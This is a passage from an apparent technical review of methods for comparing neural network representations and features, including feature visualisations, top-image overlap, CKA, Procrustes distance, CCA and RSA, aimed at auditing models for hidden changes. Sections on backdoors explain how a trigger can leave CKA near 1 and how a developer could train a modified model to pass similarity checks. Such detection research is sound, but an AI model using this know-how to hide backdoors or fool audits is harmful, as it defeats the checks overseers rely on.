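All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. People were worst at locating DINOv2's features and agreed least about what those features were, yet they were most confident about them, so confidence in a picture is a poor reason to trust it.

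Colin and colleagues also compared how similar images are in each network's representation with how similar people judge them to be. Networks that agreed with people on broad categories tended to have features that were easier to locate (a correlation of 0.84, p = 0.036). Agreement with the fine-grained judgments used to train DreamSim had no significant correlation with how easy features were to locate. With six networks and many correlations tested, this is only weak evidence that category matters more than visual detail. The comparison is also about the networks being studied, so it isn't evidence against using DreamSim to compare their pictures.

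One of their checks gives a baseline for comparing features between models. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on each network from a different random start, then searched it for features that had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with each original feature. Between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had such a match, depending on the network. If an auditor trains a new autoencoder after fine-tuning, many features may therefore seem to have disappeared even if fine-tuning left the network unchanged.

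### How a network processes a synthetic picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes feature visualisations the same way as ordinary images. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each unit there stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

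For each layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled it with two baselines:

normalised similarity = (r_v − r_d) / (r_s − r_d),

where r_v is the correlation between the visualisation and the photographs, r_s the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_d the correlation between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the normalised similarity is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

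The normalised similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same pattern. Some of the rise near the end is expected, because the program had optimised the picture to activate a unit in the last layer.

Low similarity in the earliest layers is not necessarily a problem either, since a synthetic cat may have unusual colours or textures. Low similarity is stronger evidence in the middle layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, because a good picture of a cat should have something in common with photographs of cats there. The experiment covers one network and one visualisation method, but it gives a good reason to doubt that a small distance between two synthetic pictures means the two units process ordinary images alike.

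### What the strongest response can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies however good the visualisation is. They assume that a person knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those activations are. The person can guess the midpoint for any new input and be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. This is because, for any unit and any method of interpretation, there is a possible unit with the same pictures for which the method does no better than this bound.

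Nor can the pictures guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input will produce an activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Even knowing that the unit simply adds up weighted inputs isn't enough. Let x be the amount of normal bone visible in a hand X-ray and y the visibility of a hospital tag, both between 0 and 1. Consider two units:

- Unit A computes 0.9x + 0.1y.
- Unit B computes 0.1x + 0.9y.

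Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when bone and tag are fully visible, and their minimum of 0 when neither is. Their ideal visualisations are identical, so any distance between those visualisations is zero. But for an X-ray with bone and no tag, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1.

The guarantee is possible under much stronger assumptions, for example if the unit is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people do better than chance with these pictures. But it means that a match between pictures can't establish that two units behave alike. Geirhos and colleagues also show that the pictures can differ while the unit's behaviour on ordinary images stays the same.

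### Why overlap between natural images is a better check

Natural pictures can be compared more directly. A researcho can run the same collection through both networks and count how many of a unit's top images stay the same, using top-k overlap or the Jaccard index. This measures what the unit does on real inputs, needs no perceptual metric, and doesn't depend on a visualisation program's settings. If two unrelated units each have 100 top images in a collection of 50,000, they will share 0.2 images on average, so even a modest overlap is unlikely to be chance.

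The images that enter the list also help explain the change. Suppose a unit's top 100 X-rays show wrist bones, and fine-tuning replaces 60 of them with X-rays that contain a hospital tag. The overlap falls to 0.40, and an auditor can see the tag in the new images. A distance between two synthetic pictures would give only a number, which could also reflect the starting noise.

The case for overlap is indirect, because none of these studies compared it with a distance between synthetic pictures on models with a known change. A fixed cut-off can also exaggerate small changes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that images selected by a high cut-off tend to be only just above it, so a slight shift can replace many of them. In their two-dimensional simulation, a small increase in the required activation moved about 3.5 per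 cent of the probability at the strictest setting. Their alternative weights every image by exp(βs), where s is the image's activation and β sets how strongly the top images dominate. With this weighting, the same increase moved 1.9 per cent.

The same weighting could make overlap less abrupt. If wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of image i for the two units, each set scaled to add up to 1, the soft overlap is Σ min(wᵢ, vᵢ). It equals 1 when the weights are identical and changes gradually as images move up or down the list. A small β also gives more influence to moderate activations, which matters because the top images give little information about them.

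Overlap can be too strict in another way, because two units that both respond to spaniels may have entirely different spaniels among their top images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by converting each unit's example images into a representation of their meaning and comparing these representations. DreamSim could serve a similar purpose. Either would bring back the risk of missing a small tag, so it makes sense to use them after finding a low overlap, to check whether the new images just show more of the same thing.

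The main weakness of natural pictures is that they can only come from the collection. If none of the X-rays has a tag, a unit that has started to respond to tags may keep the same top images. A feature visualisation isn't limited to the collection, which is a reason to keep using it for exploration, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend, but not as confirmation. If a synthetic picture shows an unexpected pattern, an auditor can add photographs with that pattern to the collection and check whether they enter the unit's top images.

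## How distances between representations work and what they ignore

Comparing units by the overlap between their top images requires knowing which units correspond. A unit often keeps its role after light fine-tuning, but two separately trained networks have no such correspondence, and one network may spread across many units what the other stores in a single unit. Representational distances avoid this problem by comparing whole layers.

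Distances between representations compare two tables of activations, X and Y, whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order. The tables can have different numbers of columns. The formulas below assume that the researcher has subtracted each column's average from its entries.

### Four measures and one example

In the formulas, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

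- Linear CKA is a similarity from 0 to 1: CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures how far apart every pair of inputs is in each table, then correlates the two lists: RSA = corr(dᵢⱼ, d′ᵢⱼ). Here dᵢⱼ and d′ᵢⱼ are the distances between rows i and j in X and in Y. RSA is a similarity, and the correlation can use either the distances themselves or their ranks.
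- Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects X to fit Y as closely as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain: d = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*. Q is the rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a table's singular values, which are the sizes of its separate directions of variation. Dividing each table by its overall size first keeps d between 0 and 2.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One common similarity is the average squared correlation: (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p, where p is the number of columns in the narrower table.

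*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that CKA can be read equally well as a comparison of columns or of inputs. The numerator ‖XᵀY‖² equals Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ), where xᵢ·xⱼ is the dot product of rows i and j of X, and the sum covers all pairs. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, and is closely related to RSA.

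Procrustes distance needs tables of equal width. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) adds columns of zeros to the narrower table. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) instead reduces both tables to the same number of dimensions, and treats the choice of that number as needing its own analysis.

An invented example shows how much the four measures can disagree. Two networks, A and B, each have a layer of two units. The first unit in both networks records whether a hand X-ray shows an adult or a child. The second unit records the hospital tag in network A and whether the hand is left or right in network B.

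| X-ray | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, left hand, tag | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Adult, right hand, no tag | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| Child, right hand, tag | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| Child, left hand, no tag | (−5, −1) | (−5, 1) |

Nobody could read the tag from network B's layer, yet some of the measures make the two layers look almost identical.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.998 |
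| RSA with distances | 0.999 |
| RSA with ranks | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.08 |
| CCA | 0.50 |

The age unit's activations are five times as large as the other unit's. XᵀX squares this ratio to 25, and ‖XᵀX‖ squares it again to 625, so the age unit determines almost all of CKA. CCA weights every correlation equally, and here one is 1 and the other is 0. RSA with ranks falls because the second unit determines the order of the larger distances, even though these are all between 10 and 10.2.

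CCA would still be 0.50 if the second unit's activations were only noise, at ±0.001 instead of ±1, so it may not be the best choice for an auditor even though it looks best here.

### The case for CKA over CCA

CCA is insensitive to the size of a direction because it is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches a low-variance direction a thousandfold. The other measures are invariant to fewer transformations.

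| Measure | Any invertible linear transformation | Rotation, reflection or reordering of units | Rescaling the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Not ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| RSA (straight-line distances) | Not ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Procrustes distance | Not ignored | Ignored | Ignored if the tables are first divided by their size |
| CCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

RSA often measures the distance between two inputs by the correlation between their rows instead of by straight-line distance. Reordering the units doesn't change this correlation, but some rotations do, because computing it subtracts each row's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average.

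Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons to reject CCA's broader invariance, one of which is that CCA becomes uninformative when a layer has more units than there are inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,000 images, weighted sums of the units' activations can usually reproduce any pattern over the images, so CCA gives perfect correlations whatever the networks have learned. CKA still gives different values for different layers in this situation, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the ordinary version drifts towards 1 and needs a correction.

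Another reason is that an invertible transformation can change how the network learns, even if the next layer could reverse it. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching a direction therefore affects what the network learns next, but rotating the whole space does not, at least in the linear case.

They also found that networks trained from different random starts had similar large principal components. The size of a direction is therefore partly a stable property of what networks learn, but CCA ignores it. Two networks that match only in their largest components would get the same CCA score as two that match only in their smallest. In their experiments, CKA identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different starts, while the earlier measures failed.

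These are good reasons to prefer CKA for testing whether two networks have learned broadly the same thing. They are weaker in an audit because they depend on high-variance directions mattering more than low-variance ones. A network can rely heavily on a low-variance direction if the next layer gives it large weights.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations in X.

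### Whether distance follows accuracy

Ding and colleagues tested whether CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance track what a layer's activations can be used for. They applied the deletion test described earlier for CKA to all three measures. For each measure, the table shows how much could be deleted before the distance exceeded that between two random starts, and how far the accuracy of a probe (the simple classifier that reads the layer) had fallen from 80 per cent by then.

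| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA did best on this test, but it was also the CCA-based distance that exaggerated the difference between random starts in the earlier example. By CKA, a model's seventh layer was closer to the seventh layer of a model with another random start than to its own fourth or tenth layer. By Procrustes distance, this was true only in comparison with the model's own layers four or five away from the seventh.

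These tests rest on intuitions about which changes are harmless, and Ding and colleagues realised that the intuitions could be wrong. Some random starts do produce slightly better models, so a distance that responds to them may be right. They therefore designed a more general test with four steps:

1. Collect many representations that differ in some way, such as layer or random start.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
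3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERT, a family of language models. Higher is better, but even an ideal distance would have a correlation below 1, because it should also reflect differences unrelated to the chosen task.

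| What varied | Task for measuring accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
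| Random starts of both training stages | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA and PWCCA each do best on some rows and worse on others. Procrustes distance is always close to the best on the first four rows. The averages over all six rows are 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, so the choice of measure matters much less than the kind of difference it has to track.

The row on word overlap is the most relevant to hidden defects. It covers one hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned from different random starts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On pairs where the second sentence reuses the first one's words but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The worst copies evidently relied on shared words, a spurious signal. Ding and colleagues computed all the distances from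 ordinary sentences, and the distances still correlated moderately with accuracy on the misleading pairs.

An auditor could not easily repeat this, however, because the reference was the copy that did best on the misleading sentences, and identifying that copy requires a test the auditor doesn't have. The result also didn't hold for the last two rows or for image classifiers. For 100 small ResNets tested on 19 kinds of image corruption, the average correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less in these cases, so there were smaller differences for the distances to track.

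Ding and colleagues explain CKA's weakness through its formula. If two tables have the same directions of variation and differ only in their sizes, Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between the sizes. CKA instead multiplies the squared sizes, so a few large directions dominate the result, while CCA ignores the sizes.

### How one input can decide the result

Large inputs can dominate CKA just as large directions do. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical copies of a representation and moved some of the rows in one copy a distance c in a single direction. They proved that as c grows, CKA between the copies approaches

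m/(n − m) × ‖x̄‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √R,

where m of the n inputs have moved, x̄ is the average row of those inputs before the move, and ‖x‖ is the length of a row. R is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many directions the data effectively occupy.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, R is 25, and one input of typical length moves. The limit of CKA is then 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 rows are still identical.

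This again happens because of the repeated squaring. The moved input has a dot product of about c² with itself, and computing ‖YYᵀ‖ (which equals ‖YᵀY‖) squares that to c⁴ before adding up the entries. If c is large enough, that one entry outweighs the other hundred million. CKA then compares the arrangement of 10,000 inputs with a table that shows only that one of them is unlike the rest.

The input has to move a long way, though. With these numbers, CKA would still be about 0.2 after a move of 100 times the typical row length. The same move would raise the normalised Procrustes distance to about 0.6 on its scale from 0 to 2. Procrustes distance squares the activations once instead of twice, so outliers still affect it, but less. RSA with ranks would hardly change, because only one pair in 5,000 includes the moved input.

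Moving the representations of a whole group of inputs lowers CKA much sooner. In a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that kept the classes just as separable. CKA fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In a simulation with two clusters of points, moving one cluster away from the other lowered CKA to below 0.2. Two of the three settings they tried for a common non-linear version of CKA did no better. The third was unaffected, but it mainly registers very local relationships and is generally less informative.

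Random noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can reduce their CKA to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.1. CKA falls because the noise makes all inputs about equally dissimilar, which masks their original arrangement. This happens even if the noise has no effect on the next layer.

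Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by training. They took a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs while moving the CKA values between its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent when they made all the layers look alike, 85.4 per cent when they made them all look different, and at least 85.3 per cent when they made the grid of CKA values resemble a picture of a carrot or a sword. In one of the altered networks, the training had moved some images of a single class far from the rest. Their theorem describes the same mechanism, although the training objective did not specify it.

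### Whether ordinary training produces such changes

In practice, nobody trains a network to make its CKA values form a picture of a carrot. Davari and colleagues partly accept this objection, acknowledging that many applications may never involve some of the changes they studied.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026). Their method changes a trained network's weights in small steps, choosing directions that hardly affect the outputs and correcting any drift after each step. They used it on a vision transformer to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. But by CKA, the new network was less similar to the original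 than seven other trained models and even an untrained transformer were.

None of the seven ordinarily trained models had moved that far. In a separate experiment with small recurrent networks, random steps that preserved the outputs produced CKA distances similar to those between independently trained networks. Only deliberate steering produced much larger distances. So there are networks close to a trained network that behave the same but have very different representations, though ordinary training rarely produces them.

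The low CKA in this experiment reflected a real change inside Huang and colleagues' network. A different measure, which checks whether each image keeps the same nearest neighbours, fell by a similar amount, although the researchers had not optimised for it. Both measures also fell on images that the researchers had not used in the search. The new network still placed images with similar content and colours close together, but spatial layout had much less effect on their placement. In Davari and colleagues' study, by contrast, many of the changes left almost all the relationships between inputs intact.

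*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. The gradients of their prediction loss, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each activation, also remained highly similar. The training had lowered CKA without altering how the models made their predictions. In image classifiers, the same objective did change the gradients.

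The reply fails in two situations. First, dominant inputs occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work on very wide and deep networks, in which a few inputs with unusually large activations made the later layers appear almost identical by CKA. An outlier can raise CKA if both tables share it, or lower CKA if only one table has it. Second, an auditor may not know how a model was made. A developer who wanted a modified model to pass a CKA comparison could include CKA in its training with little loss of accuracy.

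A researcher can list the lengths of the rows, recompute CKA without the longest ones, and compare the result with RSA on ranks. If the values differ greatly, a handful of inputs probably determined the original CKA value. This check won't reliably detect deliberate manipulation, because a developer could optimise against several measures at once.

High CKA can mislead even without outliers or manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with random weights. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different, and probes showed that the features were not equally useful. As with heatmaps and top images, high similarity may come largely from the architecture and the input images.

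### What a high similarity guarantees

A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. Values slightly below 1 are harder to interpret, because CKA responds weakly to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives an approximate bound. If Y is X plus a small change E, then

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖.

The bound depends on the square of the change, so a change ten times smaller gives a bound a hundred times smaller. A CKA of 0.99 can therefore correspond to a fairly large change in the activations. The squared Procrustes distance also shrinks with the square of the change, but the unsquared distance shrinks in proportion to the change.

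The square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. CKA doesn't guarantee this, as Davari and colleagues note. The guarantee matters to anyone who compares each version of a model only with the version before it.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) connects the two measures by showing that when linear CKA is nearly perfect, a rotation and rescaling must align the two representations correspondingly well. This guarantee applies only to the overall fit, which can be good even if it misses a small direction completely. In the hospital tag example, the best rotation and rescaling of network A's table reproduces 92 per cent of the variation in network B's, but none of that 92 per cent comes from the unit that records left and right.

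The geometric distance between two representations also constrains how much their linear readouts differ on average. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that predicts some target, much like a probe. Suppose we fit the best readout of the same target to each representation, compare the outputs, and average the difference over many targets. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations bounds this average difference from above and below.

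A small Procrustes distance therefore means that linear readouts mostly agree, averaged over targets. They may still disagree on a single target that an auditor cares about, such as whether the layer encodes the tag.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* states the link in terms of what one representation can predict about the other. It fits the best transformation from Z₁ to Z₂ and from Z₂ to Z₁, measures the share of variation each explains, and takes the lower share:

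S = min(1 − error₁₂ / variance of Z₂, 1 − error₂₁ / variance of Z₁).

The similarity between two layers is lowest when the researcher allows only rotations, higher when rescaling is also allowed, and highest with general linear transformations and a shift. The paper's experiments followed this order for all 12,459 pairs of layers, drawn from 58 models. For fully connected networks, the similarity under rotation and rescaling accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 91 per cent of that in RSA, but only 65 per cent of that in a version of CCA that drops small components. CKA and RSA therefore estimate roughly how well one layer can reconstruct another without distorting its shape.

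The same paper defines functional similarity by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained transformation. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the original, the later layers can use the early layers' output. Stitching often worked in one direction but not the other, so a comparison has to test both. These tests are the source of the earlier finding that very similar representations almost always work alike, but dissimilar ones often do too. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks behave differently.

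If two layers contain the same information about a fine-grained task, they also contain the same information about any task that merges its classes. The paper confirmed this with 100 classes of images grouped into 20 broader ones. The reverse isn't true, so two layers that identify age equally well may still differ in how well they identify whether an X-ray has a tag. Layers match on all tasks only if they match on every detail of the input, and a distance slightly above zero doesn't show that they do.

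### Single units and further training

CKA, Procrustes distance and the usual versions of RSA are unaffected by rotation, which can mix a layer's units freely, so they ignore how the layer's computation is divided among its units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this hides a difference in function. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for half of them they added a term to the training objective that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent.

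The table compares 20 ordinary networks with 20 specialised ones. The first four rows give similarity to the ordinary networks. Gromov-Wasserstein similarity treats each unit as a point, placed according to its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two networks' point clouds.

| Measure | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit (higher means more alike) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
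| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the first three measures changed significantly. Importance scores showed that different digits shared fewer units in the specialised networks, and these networks were also less accurate on blurred digits. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA cannot establish that two networks use the same circuits.

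That conclusion follows almost directly from the invariances, but the experiment shows that training can produce such differences. The conclusion's practical importance is less clear. Gromov-Wasserstein similarity fell by almost half while accuracy on blurred digits changed by 3.6 percentage points, so this measure may flag differences that matter little to anyone concerned with behaviour. The conclusion is more relevant to explanations of individual units, such as feature visualisations, because these can all change while CKA stays the same.

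Bertram and colleagues also compared subsets of neurons with the full population in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons scored close to the maximum similarity to the full population on both RSA and CKA. The other 95 per cent could therefore be organised quite differently without much effect on either score.

A comparison of activations also can't determine how a model will respond to further training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for the output layer, which turns the last activations into scores for each answer. For one example, the update to this layer's weights is the product of the activations a and the errors e, where e is the difference between the model's output and the right answer. The overlap between two updates is therefore

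(a · a′) × (e · e′).

Representational measures depend only on the first factor. Suppose a researcher trains the same model on the same images for two tasks, one with the possible answers "adult" and "child" and the other with "left" and "right". The activations are identical at the start, so CKA is 1. But if each task produces errors only on its own two answers, e · e′ is zero and the updates are orthogonal. No measure that uses activations alone can distinguish this case from one where the updates are identical.

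Sweeney kept a language model's prompts fixed but changed the words it had to give as answers. He then tested whether different measures could identify which of several earlier training sets would best prepare the model for a new one. Measures based only on activations were right 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the errors was right 66.7 per cent of the time. Across 100 natural subject areas, where the text also differed, measures based on activations were competitive. Ignoring the errors therefore matters most when two tasks have similar inputs but require different answers. The proof covers only output layers with the same set of possible answers, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative elsewhere.

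### Whether any measure wins overall

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues found little research on how representational measures relate to functional similarity. Besides Ding and colleagues' tests, they describe a study in which Procrustes distance and CKA both tracked functional similarity more closely than CCA did. Procrustes distance therefore has the most consistent record, but its lead over CKA is small, and a handful of studies on a few architectures can't show which measure is best in general.

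Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure may matter less than it seems. They prove that if two networks have no redundant units and solve a task hard enough to need all of them, a match under general linear transformations in two neighbouring layers implies a match between individual units. In such networks, a lenient measure and a strict one would agree. Bertram and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because recognising digits is an easy task and half of their networks had an extra training objective.

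Real networks usually contain redundancy, and Yamins and Nayebi show that raw CKA and RSA are sensitive to it. If network A had 100 copies of its tag unit instead of one, it would encode the same information, but its CKA with the original would be only 0.28, while its CCA would still be 1. In a collection of models that they cite, RSA and CKA had a correlation of only 0.64, which could reflect either such redundancy or uneven sampling of neurons in the brain recordings used for comparison.

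Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each to the kind of similarity it captures. To compare two layers, an auditor could use Procrustes distance for the overall shape, RSA on ranks to guard against outliers, and a probe for any specific property they already suspect. Disagreement between the measures then helps identify what changed. If CKA drops while RSA on ranks stays high, a few extreme inputs are a likely cause. If CKA stays high while a probe's accuracy falls, the change is probably in a direction with little variance.

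## Choosing the inputs and the baseline for comparing representations

A distance between representations can only detect differences that appear on the inputs used for the comparison. Interpreting the score also requires a baseline. A CKA of 0.8 may be low for two fine-tuned copies of one model and no better than chance for two unrelated models.

### How a backdoor can disappear from CKA

Suppose a layer's activations vary in 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. A second model is identical except for a backdoor, which adds a vector of length 10 in a new direction whenever the input contains a trigger. This is a large change, since a typical activation vector also has a length of about 10 (the square root of 100). Yet linear CKA between the two models can be anywhere from 0.37 to 1, depending only on what fraction of the comparison inputs contain the trigger.

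The calculation is easiest with covariances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write linear CKA as

CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖),

where A holds the variances and covariances of the original model's directions, B holds those of the backdoored model, and C holds the covariances between the two models. As before, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Let d be the number of ordinary directions, a the length of the added vector and e the share of inputs with the trigger. Assume that there are many inputs, and that the trigger appears independently of everything else the layer records.

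1. A has d ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖A‖ = √d.
2. In the new direction, the backdoored model's activation is a for a share e of the inputs and 0 for the rest. Its average is ae, and its variance is a²e − (ae)² = a²e(1 − e).
3. B has d ones and this extra variance on its diagonal, so ‖B‖ = √(d + a⁴e²(1 − e)²).
4. C again has d ones. The new direction contributes nothing, because no direction in the original model varies with the trigger. Therefore ‖C‖² = d.
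5. Dividing gives CKA = d / (√d × √(d + a⁴e²(1 − e)²)) = 1 / √(1 + a⁴e²(1 − e)²/d).

| Inputs with the trigger | Variance in the new direction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.37 |
| All | 0 | 1 |

When 1 per cent of inputs contain the trigger, the representations vary about as much along the new direction as along each of the 100 ordinary ones, so the new direction lowers CKA only slightly. If the trigger occurred once in a thousand inputs, CKA would stay above 0.9999.

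In the last row, every input contains the trigger, so the added vector is the same for all of them and subtracting each column's average removes it. A researcher who suspected a trigger and tested only triggered prompts would therefore get a perfect CKA score, even though the models differ. Mixing triggered and clean inputs in equal numbers maximizes e(1 − e) and therefore the drop in CKA. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, their units correspond, so comparing the column averages before subtracting them also helps.

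The length a appears to the fourth power because of the extra squaring that makes CKA favour large directions. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also analyses this effect. Changing the measure doesn't fix a poor choice of inputs. The normalised Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, would be about 0.01 if 1 per cent of the inputs were triggered and 0.21 if half were. CCA would be 1 in every row of the table, since each of the original model's 100 directions still has a perfect match.

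Davari and colleagues treat CKA's strong response to a displaced group of inputs as a weakness. The same response is useful in a search for a backdoor if the comparison inputs include enough of the displaced group.

### The same models on different data

Similarities between real models also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Similarity varied most across datasets for pairs of models with middling averages, though scores near either end of the scale have less room to vary. Relative similarities were more consistent across datasets among models trained on images without labels than among classifiers or image-and-text models. Architecture and size had little effect on this consistency.

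The data also affected how closely similarity was related to behaviour. On datasets from a single domain, CKA between two models correlated strongly with the difference in their accuracy. On datasets with many kinds of object, the correlation varied widely, and on specialised images it was consistently low. CKA computed on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence about how two models compare on X-rays.

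*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 276 pairs of language models on four sets of prompts. Similarity scores from general text and from school mathematics problems agreed less well than those from most other pairs of prompt sets. On general text, the lowest similarity was 0.106, between two sizes of Gemma 3. Models from the same family were usually more alike than other models, so a value that low is a reason to check whether a few extreme activations caused it before concluding that the models differ.

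### Vowels as a test with a known answer

When two sets of inputs give different similarities, the results alone don't show which is right. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem by using vowels, whose arrangement phoneticians can measure without a neural network. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract reflect the tongue's height and how far back it is. Plotting them gives a map of a language's vowels, and the distances on that map serve as the known answer.

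Khaous and Wisniewski asked whether trained speech models reproduce this map better than spectral features, which are simple, unlearned summaries of a sound's frequencies. They used recordings in 15 languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. For each representation, they averaged the activations over all examples of a vowel, then used rank-based RSA to compare the distances between vowels with those on the map.

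The raw RSA score is hard to interpret, so they scaled it between two reference points. The top is the score of the map compared with itself, and the bottom is the typical score of speech networks with random weights. The table gives the median similarity over the 15 languages for all 27 representations, and the last column shows where each group falls on that scale.

| Representation | Number | Similarity to the map | Position on the scale |
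|---|---|---|---|
| The map itself | – | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 | 80% |
| Spectral features | 3 | 0.854 | 71% |
| Audio compression networks | 4 | 0.842 | 68% |
| Raw resonance measurements | 1 | 0.757 | 51% |
| Speech networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 | 0% |
| Image model fed pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.330 | −35% |

An untrained network already gets a similarity of 0.50, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. The trained models beat spectral features by 0.047, which is 9.4 per cent of the distance between the anchors. Both anchors are controls, so that distance doesn't depend on the models being compared.

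### How much the choice of vowels mattered

Next, Khaous and Wisniewski varied which English vowels they included. They drew 500 random subsets of each size and computed the gap between HuBERT, a large speech model, and one set of spectral features.

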